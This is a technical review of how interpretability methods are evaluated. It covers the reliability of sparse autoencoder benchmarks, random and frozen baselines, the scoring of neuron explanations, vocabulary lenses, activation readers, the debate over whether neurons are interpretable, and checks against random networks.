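At L0 values between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption). TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations better, so ranking the designs by reconstruction would have missed this advantage. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation but worsened absorption, slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for every other design. No single L0 was best for every metric, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

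### How much scores vary by chance

SAE research advances through new designs that beat old ones by a few hundredths. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, tested whether these differences are meaningful. The audit covers sparse probing, its 113-dataset version, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation and RAVEL.

Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores comes from the test. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

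| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

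The last column follows from the standard deviation s. If a researcher runs a test once on each of two SAEs, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × s to be significant at the 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

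smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × 1.41 × s = 3.93 × s

For automated interpretation, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016, so a researcher can't tell from scores of 0.84 and 0.85 which SAE is better. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each test per SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, which brings the threshold for automated interpretation down to 0.009. (The paper gives a multiplier of 1.6 for three runs, but that doesn't follow from its formula.) The standard deviations differ by a factor of up to about two between SAEs, so the thresholds in the table are only a guide for other SAEs.

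### Scores that fall during training

Repeating a test can't reveal whether it consistently measures the wrong thing. A good test should show an SAE improving as it trains, so Chanin trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored 28 snapshots of each over 1.5 billion tokens of training.

Most scores improved during training, but TPP and SCR often got worse. With 50 or more latents ablated, both fell for all four SAEs. With 10 latents, the setting Chanin treats as standard, TPP rose but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, these results would favour stopping training early. Tests against known features also count against both metrics, although the falling scores alone could mean that training improves an SAE in most respects while making its concepts harder to remove.

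A harder and more realistic task is to tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds, and split the variation in every metric into three parts:

variant share = variation between variants / (variation between variants + between seeds + between snapshots)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed that threshold. Four were basic statistics, such as explained variance and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three were the 113-dataset probing test with one latent, the same test with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. Another twelve metrics showed weaker evidence of a difference, with shares between 0.10 and 0.20.

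For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant came first with each seed. If the winners were random, we would expect this for about 13 metrics, so the count isn't surprising. But anyone who trained each variant once and compared them on one of these nine would have picked a winner that depended on the seed. Retraining can also change the latents. Chanin cites a 2025 study in which Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained the same SAE with a new seed.

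### Checking the tests against known features

Researchers need data with known features to check whether a high score means a good SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a generator for such data. The generator has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To produce an activation, it multiplies the direction of each feature present by a random strength and adds the results. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent, as "pig" occurs only with "mammal".

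The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Two metrics compare it with the truth. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs are as close as possible:

MCC = average |cosine between a latent's direction and its paired feature's direction|

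The second metric, F1, treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its target feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the latent. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

The best F1 of any design was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar gap on language models in 2025. Every feature in this data is a simple direction, so the common defence of SAEs that real features may not be simple directions can't explain the failure here. Having too few latents may explain part of the gap, since an SAE that can't represent every feature separately can reduce its error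 by mixing several into one latent.

The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering the true features poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each the best fit to what the earlier ones left unexplained. They had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the true features less well. They were using the overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error.

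For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, five designs at seven L0 levels each, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task, for example, might be to detect feature 1,347, or either of two features. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC across the 35 SAEs, which should be clearly positive for a valid test.

| Test | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
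|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combined features (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP for rare features (10, 100, 500) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, but not F1. It also reached its ceiling early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

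TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to MCC. Chanin included the rare features in the fourth row as a negative control, assuming that an SAE with 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the rest. However, TPP correlated better with MCC on these rare features than on the features the SAEs were expected to learn.

SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but Chanin built a perfect SAE by hand, using the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation is based on only five SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower.

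Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP and rates the 113-dataset probing test as the most reliable. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five SAEBench metrics on which they ranked first. However, the F1 and MCC results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso independently support Matryoshka SAEs. RAVEL and automated interpretation need features with names, so the synthetic data can't be used to test whether these two metrics are valid. Both have low noise, but this shows only that their scores are consistent.

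Another of Chanin's checks shows that the reliable tests leave out the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE can't reconstruct its inputs properly, but its scores barely changed on sparse probing (0.858 to 0.857), 113-dataset probing (0.881 both times) and automated interpretation (0.790 both times), because these three tests use only the encoder. RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. A researcher who wants to intervene on a model with an SAE's directions therefore needs at least one test that uses the decoder.

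### Baselines with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether good scores require an SAE to learn features at all. The researchers first generated synthetic data with 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and about 20 features present at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it could in principle have found every feature.

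A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered three.

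Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are also correlated. In one respect, though, their 100-dimensional data are harder than a real model's activations, because the feature directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the overlap between random directions depends mainly on the number of dimensions and very little on the number of features. Random directions in 100 dimensions therefore overlap several times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

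The two groups also disagree about which design recovers features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so a ranking of designs may not carry over to another set-up, even when the features are known.

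For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that decide which inputs activate a latent are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- *Softly frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

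If the usual tests detect learned features, fully trained SAEs should beat all three easily. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
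| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines often score uncomfortably close to trained SAEs, but Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that they match them. Taking the best baseline for each test, they report 0.87 for the baseline against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on RAVEL, and the 0.73 from the softly frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

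The softly frozen decoder is also far from random. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still contain a sizeable learned part:

direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned direction

A softly frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature because, by Pythagoras, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. These SAEs have 73,728 latents, and the closest of that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a softly frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but training can still bring it much closer to the feature than chance would.

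Their own results suggest that the learned part matters for RAVEL. The score was 0.56 with completely fixed directions drawn at random in the same way. It rose to 0.68 when the learned part could reach 0.31, to 0.71 at 0.44, and to 0.73 at 0.60, where it was about the same as the fully trained SAE's score. The score therefore stops improving long before the directions are free to match the features.

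A simpler explanation for the frozen decoder's high probing score is that sparse probing uses only the encoder, as Chanin's shuffled decoder shows, and this baseline's encoder is fully trained. Its decoder also reflects some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions to match the overall spread of real activations. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for probing, and it scored 0.64, significantly below the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72. It also did much worse on automated interpretation, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Still, its probing score is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a concept by chance.

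Chanin's audit cites these results as complementary to its own. It also includes a stricter version of the experiment, in which all of an SAE's weights were random and only the threshold was set to give the right L0. This SAE scored clearly below the trained one on all six tests, including 0.74 against 0.86 on sparse probing with five latents and 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretation. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's scores might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

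Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the gaps between the design and each baseline one metric at a time. The gap to the frozen encoder is the most informative for tests that use only the encoder, and the gap to the fully frozen decoder is the most informative for RAVEL and other tests that use the latents' directions.

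## Scoring explanations written in words

A neuron or an SAE latent is of little use in an explanation until it has a description, such as "fires on legal terms", meaning that its activation is well away from zero on those terms. Researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another score them, as in SAEBench's automated interpretation test. The scores depend on which texts the test uses, and a description of when a neuron fires may leave out how the neuron affects the output.

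### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *simulation* scoring in 2023. GPT-4 read the texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was most active and wrote a description. It then received only the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.

simulation score = correlation between predicted and true activations

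Suppose the true activations on the six words of "The plaintiff filed a motion yesterday" are 0, 9, 4, 0, 7 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 10, 2, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. Halving every prediction would not change it, because correlation does not depend on their scale.

The OpenAI team described all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. He now sees neurons very differently, and the dispute described below is about that view.

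Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI proposed tests that use less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a judge model uses the description to predict which passages make the latent fire. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

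Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. If a latent fires on the commas in contracts, the explanation "fires on legal terms" will score well on detection because the latent fires in legal passages, but it should score badly on fuzzing, where the correct highlights fall on commas.

All of these scores depend on the judge as well as the description. A weak judge can fail even with a good description, and a strong one can sometimes guess which passages belong together without using the description. A simple control is to give the judge the description of a different latent. If accuracy is 0.80 with the right description and 0.62 with the wrong one, the right description adds 0.18. The baseline score can be high, as with the random SAE that scored 0.69 on automated interpretation.

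### Strong and weak activations

Many tests compare the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly with randomly chosen ones, which is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 1,000 passages. It fires strongly on 10, all about law, and weakly on 90, of which 20 are about law and 70 are other official documents, such as tax forms. Of the 900 passages on which it does not fire, 10 are about law and 190 are other official documents.

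The table compares two descriptions, assuming a perfect judge. The easy test uses the 10 passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and 10 random ones on which it does not fire. Precision and recall cover all 1,000 passages. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the description predicts.

| Description | Accuracy on the easy test | Precision | Recall |
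|---|---|---|---|
| "Fires on legal terms" | 99% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| "Fires on official documents" | 89% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The legal description is nearly perfect on the easy test but misses 70 of the 100 passages on which the neuron fires. Plain accuracy on all 1,000 passages would also be misleadingly high. The legal description would score 92%, but predicting that the neuron never fires would score 90%.

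Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. The description "fires on all text" has perfect recall. A description that picked out a random half of the legal passages would still have a precision of 0.75, despite missing the other half. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used this kind of change as a sanity check in 2025. When they drastically altered the concept labels, many commonly used metrics gave the same score as before.

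Whether the legal description is bad depends on how much the weak activations matter. If strong activations are 10 and weak ones are 1, the legal passages account for 120 of the neuron's total activation of 190, or 63%, even though they are only 30% of the passages on which it fires. If later layers hardly respond to an activation of 1, the description is better than its recall suggests. Testing this requires ablating the weak activations, because counting passages doesn't measure their effect on later layers.

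A description can also correctly predict when a neuron fires without explaining the neuron's effects. In 2023, Huang and colleagues at Stanford tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL on new sentences and by intervening on the neurons. Even the descriptions with the highest simulation scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named in the descriptions.

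### Reading activations through the vocabulary

Another approach is to skip the description and use the model's own vocabulary to read an activation. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer:

logits at layer k = unembedding matrix × normalised residual stream after layer k

On the Mary-and-John prompt, this gives a ranking of next tokens after every layer, so a researcher can look for the layer where "Mary" overtakes "John". The result at the last layer is exactly the model's output, but an earlier layer's ranking is meaningful only if that layer stores information in the same coordinates as the last one. Otherwise, the top-ranked words may be irrelevant.

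The *tuned lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by training an affine map for each layer to match the lens output as closely as possible to the model's final output. Like a powerful probe, a trained map may work out an answer that the model has not yet reached at that layer.

The *Jacobian lens*, from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), measures how a layer influences the output instead of training a map to predict it. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives the steps: nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer moves in response, average the responses over many prompts and positions, and multiply by the unembedding matrix. Leaving out normalisation, this gives:

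J = average change in the final residual stream per unit change after layer k

Jacobian-lens logits at layer k = unembedding matrix × J × residual stream after layer k

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the unembedding matrix reads the logit of "Paris" from the first. At layer k the model stores "Paris" in the second coordinate, as (0, 3), and a later layer adds the second coordinate to the first. The logit lens gives "Paris" a logit of 0. The Jacobian lens accounts for that addition and gives "Paris" a logit of 3.

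The average can mislead, however. If the later layer adds the second coordinate on half of all prompts and does not use it on the rest, the lens gives "Paris" 1.5 on every prompt, even those where the information never reaches the output. If the layer instead adds the coordinate on half of the prompts and subtracts it on the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses "Paris" completely.

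To check a lens, researchers intervene on the model. If the lens ranks "Paris" first, replacing the direction for "Paris" with the one for "Rome" should change what the model writes next. Elie reports that Gurnee and colleagues showed that such directions in the middle layers steer the output, but only in one family of closed models. Elie's page extends the work to open models. An AI agent ran most of those experiments and wrote most of the text, and Elie, who is not a specialist, warns that the design may not make complete sense to specialists.

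Both lenses rank the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, so they always produce some top words. A rater who reads ten of them and finds two that fit the prompt may see a theme where there is none. To measure how often this happens, researchers can mix in readouts from random vectors of the same length without telling the rater which are which. If a concept has no token of its own, lenses can only show it through related words.

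### Models that answer questions about activations

A single word can't easily express something like "the user seems to be testing me", so several methods have a language model describe activations in sentences. One of them, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), needs no training. The researcher inserts an activation while the model processes a separate prompt that asks for a description, then reads the text it generates.

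LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a language model, the reader, to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues call the trained reader an "activation verbaliser". The researcher collects activations from prompts with a known property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and inserts them into the reader in place of ordinary text. The researcher trains the reader to answer questions about that property, and can then ask it about activations whose properties are unknown.

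The reader, which answers questions about the target model's activations, is itself a language model, so its answers are fluent whether or not the activations support them. Suppose the activations come from the prompt "The capital of France is", and the reader, asked what the target model will output next, answers "Paris". The reader may have decoded "Paris" from the activations, or it may have decoded only that the prompt was about the capital of France and supplied the answer from its own training. In the second case, it would answer "Paris" even if the target model had never learned the fact.

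Li and colleagues examined this problem in 2025, in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They found that readers could succeed on the benchmarks used in earlier work without any access to the target model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the reader knew instead of what the target model knew. A reader's accuracy therefore needs a comparison:

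gain from activations = accuracy with the activations − accuracy with only the prompt's text

If a reader is right 82% of the time with the activations and 79% with only the text, the activations add just 3 points, so the 82% is little evidence that the reader is describing the model's internal state. Another control gives the reader activations from an unrelated prompt. If it still gives the same confident answer, that answer is not based on the activations.

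The most convincing tests check whether a reader can recover information that it couldn't have inferred from the prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues tested readers on models fine-tuned to hold information that never appeared in the input text. The readers recovered some of it, although they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But the researchers could score the answers only because they had planted the information themselves. There is no answer key for a deployed model's hidden goals, so a reader's answer about them is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

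### The dispute over neurons

Much of the work on SAEs began from the view that neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence.

Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, where the median neuron scored 0 out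 of 14 on an interpretability rubric.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one function each. This is a reasonable way to describe a neuron, but 90% of poles meeting the standard does not mean that 90% of neurons do.

The estimate also depends on what counts as related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and after more training "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well have called "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic. His tools also misled him about a neuron for the Titanic, which seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fired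 when the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

Cammarata writes that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations, and that he included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one. Weak activations tend to occur on related topics. For example, the Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines.

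Goodfire's companion study replaced judgement with prediction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions, which they scored in several ways:

- For detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
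- For simulation, they ablated a neuron and put simulated activations in its place, for the range in which it fires strongly. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- For *input synthesis*, a model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from the easy kind of comparison, which a description that is much too broad can also pass. That score would not carry over to ordinary text, where strong firing is rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages where it does and on passages where it doesn't, the neuron will fire strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge flags.

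The simulation result is better evidence because it tests the description against the model's performance as well as the neuron's activity, but it is easy to misread. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that increase can be reversed, recovering 73% of the reversible part removes 0.058, or 58% of the full increase. Input synthesis is hard to pass by accident, but it checks only that the description includes something that makes the neuron fire and can't detect what the description omits.

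Tigges and colleagues justify their focus on strong activations with an ablation. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token in the model's experts (groups of neurons that it switches on selectively), and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activity by the components that drive it and use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one with far more causal importance than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

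Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported related findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so they applied the Jacobian lens to that vector to see which words it promotes.

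One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", though judged only by its inputs it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

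In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used descriptions and lens readouts to pick neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions are accurate enough to find useful neurons.

These studies support the claim that a few words can describe the strong activations of most neurons. Their percentages can't be combined or compared, because the 90% is a judgement about jobs, the 95% is a judge's accuracy on selected text, and the 1% measures how often two concepts coincide.

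Several researchers doubt that this changes much. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) summarises the magazine's account of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update.

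Potts and Hilton were responding to the essay, before the two November studies appeared. Prediction scores now support the claim about single neurons, so "hunch" seems too harsh a word for it. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because a good description of every neuron could still leave us not knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an output. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

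A LessWrong post from late November gives this objection some weight. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the ablation of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer stay active on each token, so understanding one prediction would require far more descriptions than anyone would read.

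In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. Safety work needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters suggests testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The user also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

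### Whether explanations help people

The same standard applies when the reader is a person. For human interpretability, one of Barez and colleagues' five dimensions, a basic metric is:

explanation utility = people's accuracy at predicting the model with the explanation − their accuracy without it

*Debugging utility* is the difference in debugging success rate between people who have the explanation and people who don't. If 14 of 20 engineers find a planted fault with the explanation and 9 of another 20 find it without, the debugging utility is 25 percentage points. Both groups should see the same prompts and outputs, or the explanation will get credit for information that was available without it.

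Experiments on image models show why the group without an explanation is necessary. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested *feature visualisations*, synthetic images optimised to strongly activate one unit of a network. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with the visualisations and 60% without any, so the explanation utility was 7 points. Comparing with the 50% expected from guessing would have given 17 points. Participants did about as well, at 66% to 67%, when they were shown ordinary photographs that activated the unit instead of synthetic images.

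Participants scored much higher on an easier task in an earlier experiment by the same group. They chose which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit, and were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Both photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, so the gap between the two experiments resembles the gap between a description's scores on top examples and its scores on all other examples.

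Those experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret when the model is given later architectural improvements but keeps the same size and training data. This is his own assessment, and repeating the prediction task on the new version would show whether other people also find the neurons easy to interpret.

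Some explanations are meant to teach people something instead of helping them predict a model. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes a study, published in 2025, in which the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim had four grandmasters solve puzzles to learn concepts from the chess system AlphaZero, without explanations in words. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how completely. Four participants are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice with much confidence.

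When people rate explanations, or decide whether a neuron has one job, they also need to agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading if most answers are the same. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each say that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and they give the same answer for 86% of poles. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is low. Both raters report 90%, but they mostly disagree about which poles make up the other 10%.

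## Testing the instruments on random and known networks

An instrument can give a convincing result on a network that contains nothing for it to find. Researchers can check for this by running the instrument on a network with random weights. They can also run it on a network whose mechanism they already know, or repeat a measurement to see whether the result changes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict what the photographs showed. An MRI scan divides the brain into many small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain no signal, about 500 will still pass a test with a 5% false-positive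 rate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from Maxime Méloux's research group, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects cases in which attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These include image maps that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's later layers, and non-linear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted perfectly to untrained models. For sparse autoencoders, it cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). That paper randomises the language model, whereas the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues randomise parts of the SAE.

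The group also ran its own version of the salmon experiment. It put 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, took the main directions of variation in each layer, and correlated them with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but a correction for multiple tests should remove them. That correction would not remove a second result, in which a probe trained on the same activations did better than chance even though the network was untrained.

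### Random networks as a baseline

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many copies with new random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048 if none of them match, so the test can take fairly little compute.

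The group compared trained networks with 100 random networks on each of three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. For this task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers after them were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Comparing the layers only with guessing would have attributed to them information that was already in the embeddings.

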